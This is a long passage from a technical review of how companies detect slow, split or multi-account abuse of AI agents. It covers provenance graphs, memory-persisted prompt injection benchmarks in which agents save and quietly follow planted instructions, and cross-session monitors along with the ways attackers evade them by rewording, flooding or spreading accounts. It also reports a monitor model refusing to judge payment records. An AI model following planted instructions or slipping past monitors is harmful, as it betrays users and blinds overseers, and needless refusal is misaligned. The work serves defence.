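*HOLMES*, an earlier system that Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) designed from case studies of real intrusions, starts from knowledge of how attackers work. Expert-written rules translate low-level events into suspicious behaviour, such as the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. HOLMES then looks for related suspicious flows of information and draws a summary of the attacker's actions as they happen.

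This makes an alarm much easier to understand than one from UNICORN, but someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Han and colleagues report that both approaches found all the attacks against FreeBSD and Linux machines in the DARPA data.

Later systems replaced hand-written rules and histograms with neural networks. KAIROS, published in 2024, learns how a healthy machine's graph changes over time and gives each event an anomaly score. In *APT-MCL*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single kind of feature can cover every attack. They contrast a data thief, which runs sensitive commands and contacts a remote server, with ransomware, which performs tens of thousands of file and registry operations. ThreaTrace, an existing detector, had F1 scores of 0.965 and 0.948 on two public data sets but only 0.242 on their ransomware data.

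APT-MCL therefore trains one model on the types of event around each node and another on signs of sensitive behaviour. Each model's provisional labels then help train the other. Lv and colleagues report that this improved detection across different kinds of attack. They also assume that malicious nodes behave distinctively, but the copying agent barely does.

### Too many links and too much data

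A causal link in the graph shows only that information could have flowed. Suppose the agent's process runs for 60 days and opens 200 records a day. Any message it sends at the end links back to 12,000 earlier reads. Researchers call this dependence explosion. Recording what happens inside each program removes many false links, but Li and colleagues put the overhead at two to ten times.

AI agents make the problem worse because a language model processes all the text in its context together, so any document there could have influenced any later action. Splitting the agent's process into sessions helps because it limits the possible causes of an action to what the model received in the same session.

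Storage is the next difficulty. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a bank with 20,000 machines generates about 70 petabytes of logs a year, or 3.5 terabytes per machine. If each of the company's 2,000 agents ran on its own machine and produced as much, they would generate 7 petabytes a year, almost 10,000 times the size of the agent log. The company would have to discard redundant events or keep full system records only for machines that handle sensitive data. Discarding old events could break the link between the events in March and April.

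False alarms also accumulate over long periods. Many detectors use the highest score from a harmless calibration period as their alarm threshold. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show what this implies if harmless behaviour stays the same:

expected false alarms = *N*(test) / (*N*(calibration) + 1)

The *N*s are the numbers of harmless nodes scored in each period. If activity is steady and each node gets one score, one week of calibration and 120 days of monitoring give about 17 false alarms per machine. In one of Moon and colleagues' experiments, using less of the same calibration data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

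Real behaviour changes over time. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors, including KAIROS, with data from two commercial security services. In the DARPA data, over 96 percent of processes had fewer than 20 percent unfamiliar events. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65 percent of processes, and for about 20 percent every event was unfamiliar. When harmless activity changed frequently, three of the detectors had false positive rates above 23 percent with no attack present. Xiao and colleagues' correction reduced a rate of about 25 percent to about 10 percent. At that rate, the fleet's 400,000 daily record openings would still produce about 40,000 false alarms a day.

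The detectors also transferred poorly. On a Windows test machine, their average AUROC was 0.87 after training on the same machine, 0.60 after training on another Windows machine and 0.49 after training on Linux. The averages were 0.61 on a real mining attack and 0.57 on a real data theft attack, not much better than guessing.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading detectors in one framework. It concluded that none was ready for practical use and that a simple neural network matched or beat the best results on five of seven DARPA data sets. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) refers to nine data sets in its summary of the study, so "five of seven" may not cover the whole test.

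The simple network, Velox, predicts an event's type from the text that describes its two ends, such as a file path and a command line. A large prediction error counts as an anomaly. Velox ignores the rest of the graph by design. Bilot and Pasquier had not expected this to work so well. They question whether the DARPA data are realistic, because the harmless background activity is artificial and the attacks are conspicuous.

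Bilot and Pasquier also found that some earlier studies had inflated their results by counting thousands of nodes as malicious, including harmless ones within two steps of the attack. After checking the records by hand, they counted between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per data set.

According to Moon and colleagues, ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on the CADETS data. Seven of them were on nodes marked as malicious in ThreaTrace's own list, a precision of 0.7 percent. The reported precision was 94 percent because alarms on nearby nodes also counted as correct.

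Their audit also weakens the 2025 results. The released code for Velox and for Orthrus, a more complex detector from the same research group, used the test labels to choose which saved version of the model to report. Moon and colleagues repeated the comparison without this advantage. They measured attack detection precision, which is 1 when a detector finds every attack without false alarms.

| Detector and data | Version chosen with test answers | Final version |
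|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Velox still wins on one data set and Orthrus on the other, so the claim that a simple method can compete still holds. But neither reproduced the near-perfect scores that Bilot and Pasquier reported for both, at least in these configurations. Moon and colleagues also found a programming error that gave Velox information about how many connections each node had, and they corrected it for the comparison above. KAIROS scored only 0.01 on CADETS, and an analyst working down its ranking would have had to check about 8,800 nodes on average to find at least one from every attack.

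Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler method in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They listed the program names and paths that appeared during training and flagged every process that wasn't on the list. At the standard thresholds, this list had a higher F1 score than all four learned detectors on all four DARPA data sets. On THEIA, where the records contain much more descriptive text, their own graph-based model ranked malicious processes far better than the other learned detectors and, with a lower threshold, also beat the list.

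Graphs may therefore help when the records are detailed enough, but most of the standard data can't show whether they do. The data are also a poor guide to slow abuse through agents. A list of familiar programs would never flag the copying agent, which uses the same program every day of the theft.

Backward tracking doesn't depend on these detection scores. If a count or a customer's complaint provides a starting point, the graph can help investigators find the cause even if no detector can identify the attack in it.

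### Connecting system records with agent logs

For the data sent on 14 April, the operating system would record that the agent's process read its memory file and then opened a connection, but not which sentence in the file led to the connection or whether a user had asked for it.

The agent's log can contain the user's request, the text from memory and the tool call. But if the tool runs a script that starts another program, the log may show only the script's final output. That program could open a connection that never appears in the log.

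*AgentSight* (2025) describes the same division in existing products. Langfuse and LangSmith, two tools for monitoring AI applications, trace events inside the application but miss what other processes do. Falco and Tracee record a program's requests to the operating system but lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. AgentSight monitors from the system side using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. It can therefore observe an agent without relying on the agent's own software to report what it does.

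To connect the two kinds of record, the company has to match each tool call with the processes it started. This is straightforward if the agent's software passes the action's identifier to every new process. Otherwise, the company must rely on process numbers and times. The fleet performs about 12 actions a second on average, so if all the agents shared one server, matching by time to the nearest second would leave about a dozen candidates for each event. PROV-AGENT's links between prompts, model calls and tool runs could form the agent's half of the combined graph.

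The combined graph would show that the note was in the model's context when the model requested the transfer. To test whether the note caused the request, the company could rerun the session with simulated tools, both with and without the note. It should run each version many times because models don't always give the same answer. If the model requests the transfer in 80 of 100 runs with the note and in none without it, the note was almost certainly a cause. This test is possible only if the company saved the full text of the session and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

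### How an instruction loses its origin

Agents often store a summary of what they read, and a summary can leave out who said something. The note from the supplier's document might change like this:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Supplier's document | Customers should send copies of all invoices to our archive address. |
| Note after the first session | The supplier wants copies of invoices sent to its archive address. |
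| Memory after a later clean-up | Send copies of invoices to the archive address. |

The final version of the note looks like a company rule. It contains nothing to indicate to a model reading it in April that an outsider was the source, and an investigator who searches for the document's exact wording won't find that wording in the note. The provenance graph still connects the document to the memory file, but it also connects everything else the agent read before writing the note. If the agent later merges 30 notes into one summary, any of the 30 could be the source of any sentence in it.

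The software around the model can keep track of where each note came from by attaching a source identifier to it and copying the identifiers of all summarized notes to the summary. It shouldn't leave this to the model, which may omit or invent a source. The software can also attach a trust label. Lv and colleagues describe an earlier detector, SLEUTH, that used labels for trustworthiness and sensitivity in its rules for detecting attacks on ordinary computers.

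Giving each summary the lowest trust level among its sources would be cautious, but after enough merging, most of the memory would be marked untrusted. If one note in 20 comes from outside, a summary of 30 randomly chosen notes has a 79 percent chance of including at least one outside note. Summarising outside material separately would keep the trust labels useful.

### Planted instructions that persist in memory

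*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an instruction planted in one session affects an agent's decisions in a later one. In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. The researchers then remove the note. In a new session, a user asks for a routine summary, and the agent produces a complete one that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

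The benchmark has 288 such cases, covering harm to users, to the owners of a workspace and to outsiders. In 192 of them, the instruction is in outside material such as a calendar entry or a spreadsheet. In the other 96, it comes directly from a collaborator with few privileges. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked whether the agent had saved the rule, counting a paraphrase as a match if it kept the full meaning. If it had, they started a new session without the original material.

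When the instruction came from outside material, the agents saved it in about 83 percent of runs. Of those runs, between 59 and 76 percent ended with the attacker's choice in the finished work, depending on the agent and model. Judges found visible anomalies, such as loops or contradictions, in only 3 to 8 percent. On average, in 56 percent of the runs where the agent had saved the instruction, it adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no anomaly. A monitor that checked only for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed all of these runs.

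The 83 percent figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and the researchers could ask a second time. GPT-5 also judged the results, including those of agents that ran on GPT-5, and both models date from 2025.

A smaller test avoids some of these problems. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked products on a web page where a seller's image contained a request to remember a preference for that seller's product. The agent saved the preference in 52.5 percent of 240 runs and later followed it in 40 percent. With a clean image, it made the same choice in 2.5 percent. In six runs, the agent followed the planted preference even though a check of its memory had found no saved rule, so inspecting memory doesn't catch every case.

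Wang and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasts by inserting unrelated sessions between the original two. Among GPT-5 runs that had saved the rule, adoption fell from 70 percent with no sessions in between to 60 percent with four. For Gemini, it fell from 62.5 to 50 percent. The decline wasn't steady, and in a few cases the attacker's choice appeared only after the extra sessions. An agent completes far more than four sessions in six weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a planted rule would last that long.

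For the expense report, the company could compare the recipient in the summary with the one in the original record. This check works like the declared-task baseline and doesn't depend on the agent behaving oddly. Investigators could start from a mismatch and trace the rule back through the agent's memory.

Investigators would also need old copies of that memory, since the agent may have rewritten it many times. If the company saved a copy every day for 120 days and the rule stayed in memory once it appeared, they could find the day it arrived by halving the remaining period with each check, which would take at most seven copies. They could then use the combined graph to find the documents the agent read that day.

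## Combining evidence from many sessions of one user

A provenance graph connects two sessions only if data passed between them on a system that the company records. A person who splits a harmful task can move the data themselves by saving the result of one session and pasting what they need into another. The company then has separate sessions linked only by the user's account. As Isak and Dressman point out, only the user has the finished product, so the defender has to reconstruct it from its parts.

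### Four designs

| Design | What the judging model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | One session at a time | Parts that look harmless separately |
| Full history | All of the user's sessions, in order | Harmless material that hides the evidence |
| Short list | The most suspicious messages, usually 20 to 50 | Early messages whose importance becomes clear only later |
| Inventory | Each session once, to record which parts of known harms it produced | Harms that no expert has described |

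The designs also differ in how much text the model has to process. Suppose a user has one session a day for 120 days, and each session contains 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model that rereads the full history after every session processes about 36 million tokens, while one that reads each session once processes 600,000. The short list and the inventory stay close to the lower figure because only a small summary carries over from one session to the next.

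### Split tasks within one conversation

A harmful task split into parts is easiest to detect when all the parts are in one conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on 582 conversations in which a user divided a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. They measured recall at a false positive rate of at most 10 percent. They also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, defined as after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the goal.

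| What the monitor judged | Recall | First flag at a useful time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the rest | 78% | 33% |
| The requests so far, taken together | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a model had extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped, but the monitor that received one message at a time still caught 78 percent, so many of the parts in this test were less innocent than a careful abuser's would be. The timing figures are somewhat too favorable because Pramod and colleagues used the test data to choose the best threshold for each monitor.

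Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. In a separate test where the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations with most models. Stopping such a conversation achieves little, but a company that tracks users over months should keep the flag, because a refused request is still evidence about the user.

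Whether a monitor judges requests or actions matters more when the company doesn't know who is behind the abuse. On prompt injection attacks, the monitor that judged the requests had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action had 0.985.

Harmful tasks split into smaller steps are harder to recognise when mixed with unrelated work. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, the best monitors identified harmful intent with 86 percent accuracy, but mixing harmless subtasks into the sequence sharply reduced accuracy. Using more capable models or groups of monitors did not reliably solve the problem.

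Test results can also overstate a detector's accuracy if attackers and honest users differ in how much they write. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found this flaw in an existing data set, CoSafe. Every attack in it had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would score perfectly. In their own benchmark, every conversation has eight user messages. The flaw would be worse in a test of long histories, because a detector could do well by flagging anyone who used the service a lot.

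### Why long transcripts mislead monitors

In practice, long transcripts make a model's judgement worse, so giving it everything the user has done may not be the safest design, even though this leaves nothing out.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this with records of an agent that reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They added harmless searches until the longest records exceeded 50,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, the agent paid a misspelled address, paid the wrong person, ignored a restriction on spending or split one prohibited transfer into several smaller ones. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious each record was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average scores of harmful records with those of harmless records that were otherwise the same.

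With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the scores of harmful and harmless records shrank almost to zero in the longest records, mainly because harmless records also received high scores. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could score harmless records higher than harmful ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, in which a model that loses track of who was owed what treats ordinary payments as suspicious. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

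One proposed method, ledger-based monitoring, divides the work between two models. The first reads the whole record and extracts relevant facts into a ledger without judging them. For split payments, the ledger lists the repeated payments with their recipients and amounts. The second model receives only the ledger and gives it a suspicion score. With this method, Sonnet 4.5 kept a difference of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest records.

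The neutral wording also prevented refusals. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the split payments directly, it refused in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the length of the record. It apparently treated the question as a request for help with money laundering.

The experiment probably overstates the value of dividing the work, because the two monitors also received different instructions. The ordinary monitor was told to look for suspicious behaviour in general, while the ledger's extraction instructions were specific to each violation. For split payments, for example, the instructions were to extract repeated actions. The judging model also had to give the highest score to any ledger that contained a refusal, which could raise the scores of harmful records even if the analysis was no better.

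A ledger can also be so neutral that it hides the harmful pattern in slow abuse. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered some scores for split payments. Three payments of $3,100 look unremarkable unless the judging model is also given the user's rule against a single large transfer, so the ledger should include the relevant rule as well as the actions.

Some models lose more accuracy than others as sessions get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A company should test its monitor on histories as long as those it plans to check.

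### CSTM-Bench and the short list

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) extended the comparison to separate sessions with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. In 26 of its scenarios, an attack is spread over a few sessions among many harmless ones. The other 28 scenarios are harmless, but half of them resemble attacks. In one type, a long series of legitimate approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing.

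Azarafrooz compared three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session alone, one received every user message in chronological order, and one received a list of at most 50 messages. To build the list, software converts each message into an embedding, a set of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. A message goes on the list if its embedding is farther from the centre of these examples than about 90 percent of the examples are.

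Another Claude model then reworded the attack sessions that the single-session reader had flagged, to make them look like authorised work. It had to keep details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions. Azarafrooz did not change the harmless scenarios, so the false alarms stayed the same.

| Reader | Attacks caught before rewording (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on attack-like harmless cases (of 14) | False alarms on ordinary harmless cases (of 14) |
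|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 26 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Full history | 23 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Short list | 25 | 19 | 3 | 0 |

Before the rewording, every attack contained at least one session that looked wrong by itself. Afterwards, 12 attacks had no such session. The full-history reader caught five of those 12 but missed six attacks that the single-session reader still caught.

The longest history took up less than 15 percent of the text that the model could process at once, so lack of space doesn't explain these misses. Azarafrooz argues that the harmless sessions outweighed the evidence, so the model treated the whole history as routine work with a few oddities. Length made harmless records look suspicious in Yang and colleagues' test, and here it also made harmful ones look normal.

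After rewording, the short-list reader caught seven attacks that the full-history reader missed, and missed one that the full-history reader caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. The result favours the short list but is far from conclusive. Azarafrooz describes all the differences as directional because the sample is small.

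Claude models did both the judging and the rewording, so the results may not apply to other model families. The short-list reader had its own instructions, which may account for part of its advantage. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which publishes a plug-in based on a similar list, so the company has an interest in the result.

For slow abuse, the largest gap in the test is that the list never filled up, so no earlier message had to be removed to make room. The attack scenarios contained 22 to 40 messages, and the list holds 50. The list helped by leaving out messages that resembled permitted work, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after a year, when newer suspicious messages would have filled it several times over.

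### Magnet's inventory

Isak and Dressman first measured how much a user gains from splitting a task. They had nine models attempt two types of harmful task, phishing and assembling an incendiary device, in 1,080 runs. A run counted as a success if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist.

The average success rate was 18.7 percent when the user put all parts of the task in one prompt, 26 percent when they spread the parts over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when they used separate sessions. Results varied widely by model, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

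The detector Magnet keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the parts that each known harm requires. After every session, a model reads the agent's outputs and marks which of those parts they contain. It doesn't receive the user's messages, so an invented purpose in a request can't directly affect what it marks.

A harmless project, such as opening a café, can illustrate the calculation. Suppose it has five parts: a menu, a floor plan, a supplier list, a staff rota and a price list. Each session produces a row of five digits, with a 1 for each part the session contains and a 0 for the rest.

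| Session | Result | Row | Inventory so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Menu | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | Floor plan | 01000 | 11000 |
| 3 | Revised menu | 10000 | 11000 |
| 4 | Supplier list | 00100 | 11100 |

Magnet combines the rows with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 in the inventory if any session has a 1 in that position:

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR *v*₃ OR *v*₄ = 11100

The user now has three of the five parts. If the company's limit is 60 percent, Magnet raises an alarm after the fourth session. The result would be the same if the sessions were an hour or a year apart, with any number of unrelated sessions between them. The alarm also shows a reviewer which parts the user has and which are missing.

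An inventory lists each part only once, so it can't measure repetition. The copying agent from the earlier example would add "customer record" on the first day, and its other 1,199 thefts would add nothing. The company still needs the cumulative counts to catch that agent.

Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios to compare Magnet with a single-session detector and a short list of 20 messages, with the same model for all three. The published percentages are consistent with an equal split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, and the counts in the table assume that split.

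| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| Short list | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Inventory | 75.0% | 95.5% | 126 | 6 |

The large improvement comes from combining sessions at all. The inventory caught only five more attacks than the short list, a difference that could easily be chance. Isak and Dressman's definition of an attack may also favour the inventory, because both that definition and Magnet's alarm depend on how many parts the user obtained.

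Six false alarms among 168 harmless cases is a rate of 3.6 percent. At that rate, a service with 100,000 honest users would have about 3,600 of them to investigate. The real number could be higher or lower. The harmless cases included failed attacks, some of which a reviewer would probably want to know about. The rest came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and Isak and Dressman did not separately test honest users with long histories.

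### Whether short lists work

Azarafrooz recommends a short list, which appears to conflict with Isak and Dressman's view that a single verdict on a compressed history is "the wrong primitive". They rely mainly on a test in which an attacker floods the history with copies of one malicious session to push other evidence off the list.

| Copies of the session | Short list's recall | Inventory's recall |
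|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The list worked about as well as the inventory when there were 5 to 15 copies, but its recall dropped at 20 copies, which is the number of places on the list. This suggests the copies filled the list and left no room for the other parts of the attack.

Azarafrooz's list has a rule that guards against this. When the list exceeds 50 messages, it merges two that are close in meaning, with a preference for those that looked more suspicious, so identical copies would merge first. Isak and Dressman's list has no such rule, so their result shows a weakness in one version of the design. Neither study tested copies that an attacker had paraphrased, which would be harder to merge.

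Isak and Dressman also argue that harmless sessions dilute the evidence on a compressed list. Their own experiment doesn't support this, because adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three detectors.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries and compared two ways of keeping a limited history. A rolling window of recent queries worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker added enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out. A list of each user's 30 most suspicious queries was less vulnerable to this. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, using the list instead of judging queries separately raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

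An attacker who added many harmless queries could still raise the list's false positive rate considerably, partly because honest users also accumulate suspicious entries as they make more queries. If one honest query in 50 looks suspicious by mistake, a user with 400 honest queries has about eight suspicious entries.

Together, the studies show that a short list of messages is much better than judging sessions separately. The list should rank messages by suspicion instead of date and merge duplicates. Isak and Dressman's results don't show that an inventory catches many more attacks, but a flood of messages can't remove a part from an inventory.

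A company could reasonably use both. Magnet can't detect a harm that is missing from its catalogue, but Azarafrooz's list could, because it requires only a description of what the agent may do. An inventory may in turn be less sensitive to reworded requests because it uses the agent's outputs, though rewording a request may also change the output. Nobody has tested this on CSTM-Bench.

### Remembering and forgetting

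An inventory that never drops old items can mistakenly link a long-term user's unrelated work. Over several years, an honest office worker may create a login page, a password email and a mailing list for three unrelated reasons. Magnet would eventually combine them as though they belonged to one project.

Suppose a harm has five parts and the alarm goes off at three. Each part also appears in one honest session in 200, independently of the others, and users have one session a day. If the inventory remembers *n* days, the chance that it contains a given part is:

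*q* = 1 − (199/200)^*n*

With a 90-day memory, *q* is 36 percent, and the chance that an honest user has at least three of the five parts is 26 percent. A shorter memory reduces this chance but makes it easier for a patient user to avoid the alarm. A user who never has three parts in memory at once needs about twice the memory's length to collect all five.

| Length of memory | Honest users above the limit on a given day | Time needed to collect all five parts without an alarm |
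|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% | 60 days |
| 90 days | 26% | 180 days |
| 180 days | 67% | 1 year |
| 1 year | 97% | 2 years |

No row is satisfactory, because a user could avoid a 30-day memory's alarm by spreading the parts over the example's 120-day campaign, while almost every honest user would trigger an alarm with a one-year memory. The exact figures depend on the assumption of one session in 200, but the conflict between catching slow campaigns and not flagging honest users remains for any parts that honest people also need.

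The company could raise an alarm only when a user has all five parts. With a 90-day memory, this lowers the share of honest users above the limit from 26 percent to 0.6 percent. But when the alarm comes, the user already has everything, and if the model overlooks one part, there is no alarm at all. A patient user could also avoid the alarm by spreading the five parts over a little more than 90 days.

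A better solution is to keep rare parts in a user's inventory longer than common ones. If a part appears in only one honest session in 20,000, fewer than 2 percent of honest users will have it in their inventories after a year. The company could keep such a part for several years and delete common ones, such as a login page, after a month. Isak and Dressman suggest that future work give parts different weights, but their current version treats them equally.

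The company can also check whether the parts belong together. If the inventory stores a link to the session that produced each part, a model can reread those sessions when a user reaches the limit. A login page for one organisation and a password email for another are probably unrelated, but if both imitate the same bank, a reviewer should look at them. This check takes little computation because it covers three to five sessions instead of the whole history. It works only while the company still has the text of those sessions.

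How long a message stays on a short list is less predictable. The list has no fixed time limit, so an early message can remain for years if few suspicious messages follow it. For a busy user, the same message might drop off within days, so the company could end up keeping messages longest for the people who use the service least.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT uses to carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. A model writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a summary and how long it should influence later replies.

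In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in cases involving suicide or self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect later conversations until the summary expired.

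These tests used difficult cases that OpenAI designed, and they measured how the model replied rather than whether it detected slow abuse. The summaries don't yet cover cyber attacks or biology, but they show that a large service can keep selected evidence about a user without keeping every conversation in view.

All of these methods depend on knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker stays with one account. A user who obtained one part through each of five accounts would have five nearly empty inventories, and no vendor would have the complete set if the user spread the requests across several vendors' models.

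## Finding accounts that work together

Spreading a campaign over several accounts makes both counts and inventories less effective at detecting it. Suppose the thief in the customer-records example controls ten agents and takes one record a day through each. The company still loses ten records a day, but each agent's daily average rises only from 200 to 201.

The table shows how long the theft would have to continue to have an even chance of being detected. It uses the earlier check on an agent's total, with the limit at 3.89 standard deviations.

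| What the company adds up | Days needed |
|---|---|
| One agent that takes all ten records | 60 |
| Each of the ten agents separately | 6,050 |
| The ten agents together | 605 |
| The ten agents together, counting only records of customers they weren't serving | 6 |

The sum of the ten counts includes ten times as much theft as a single count but only about three times as much random variation. The last row again assumes that an innocent agent opens four such records a day by mistake.

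The company still has to know which ten agents to combine. Its fleet of 2,000 contains about 3 × 10²⁶ possible groups of ten, and a huge number of innocent groups would exceed the limit by chance, so the company needs other evidence that the accounts work together.

### Links between accounts

| Link | Why it is hard to spread | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Every paid account needs a working card | A firm or family pays for several accounts |
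| Device | Separate devices cost money, and imitating them takes skill | Colleagues share a computer |
| Network address | Each account needs its own connection | An office or mobile network shares one address |
| Timing | One program often runs all the accounts | People work the same hours |
| Reused wording | One set of instructions produces all the requests | People copy a public template |
| Shared target | The parts have to fit the same victim | Many people research a well-known company |

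Attackers can pay to avoid some of these links. Anthropic found networks that used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Attackers can also easily randomise the timing of their requests and use another model to reword them.

The target is harder to change because it is the reason for the campaign. But the tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* show that an attacker can leave the target's details out of many subtasks, so the target may be identifiable in only one or two accounts.

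A link also has to be rare to be good evidence. Suppose one in 100 pairs of unrelated accounts uses the same network range, and one in 1,000 shares an unusual phrase. If these links are independent, one pair in 100,000 has both. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, so about 50,000 unrelated pairs would still match. A third independent link, also found in one pair in 1,000, would reduce that to about 50. Real links are less independent, since colleagues often share an address, a template and a timetable.

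Many people can also use a single account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the application took one customer about an hour. An inventory for that account would have mixed all these customers' work. The company has to separate the conversations in such an account by content before it can combine those that belong together.

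### How a stateful online monitor works

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups conversations by content, whichever accounts they come from. It is "stateful" because it keeps evidence from earlier requests, and "online" because it makes a decision while each new request is waiting. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the current conversation and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
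2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector (a list of numbers) *e*, as in Azarafrooz's short list.
3. The software compares *e* with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster and picks the cluster with the largest dot product, ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If even that value is below a set limit, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one and shifts its centre slightly.
4. The software stores the request and its score in the cluster, leaves out exact duplicates and adds up the *k* highest scores.
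5. If the sum passes a threshold, and at least *k* stored requests exceed a minimum score, a second model reads the most suspicious items together. It then allows or refuses the current request.

A request that looks suspicious by itself, but not enough for an outright refusal, also goes to the second model.

Suppose *k* is 4, the threshold for the sum is 2.5 and the minimum score is 0.5. Six accounts send requests that fall into the same cluster:

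| Account | Score | Sum of the four highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| E | 0.55 | 2.41 |
| F | 0.71 | 2.57 |

No request scores close to 0.9, a level that might justify refusing a request on its own. The sixth request pushes the sum over the threshold, and the second model reads the requests from A, C, D and F together. The sum no longer includes B's harmless request. If all the scores were added instead, a popular harmless topic could reach the threshold just by getting many requests.

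The second model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It receives text, scores and session identifiers, but no payment or device details. A company could add links based on those details as separate evidence.

### Why it is fast enough for live traffic

After the standard monitor's score, the work for each request is roughly:

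cost = *dM* + *M* log *M* + *qC*

Here *d* is the length of the vector, *M* is the number of clusters and *C* is the cost of the second model. The value of *q* is 1 if the software calls that model and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a service has 10 million earlier conversations in 20,000 clusters. The monitor compares a new request with 20,000 cluster centres instead of 10 million conversations. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would mean comparing about 50 trillion pairs. If the second model costs 20 times as much to run as the first and handles 1 percent of requests, it adds only 20 percent to the cost of scoring.

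In Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, about 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor. Storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters, so keeping evidence for months looks practical. But they measured delay by the number of attacker requests, not in days, and did not test whether evidence would still help four months later.

### Results in simulated traffic

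In the attacks, a weak model received a complete cybersecurity task and split it among stronger agents, presenting each part as ordinary engineering. The weak model alone solved none of ten hard exercises, but with these agents it solved 37 to 40 percent. The standard monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier ones.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 such attacks among harmless coding and web conversations and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

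| Harmless traffic, relative to harmful | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
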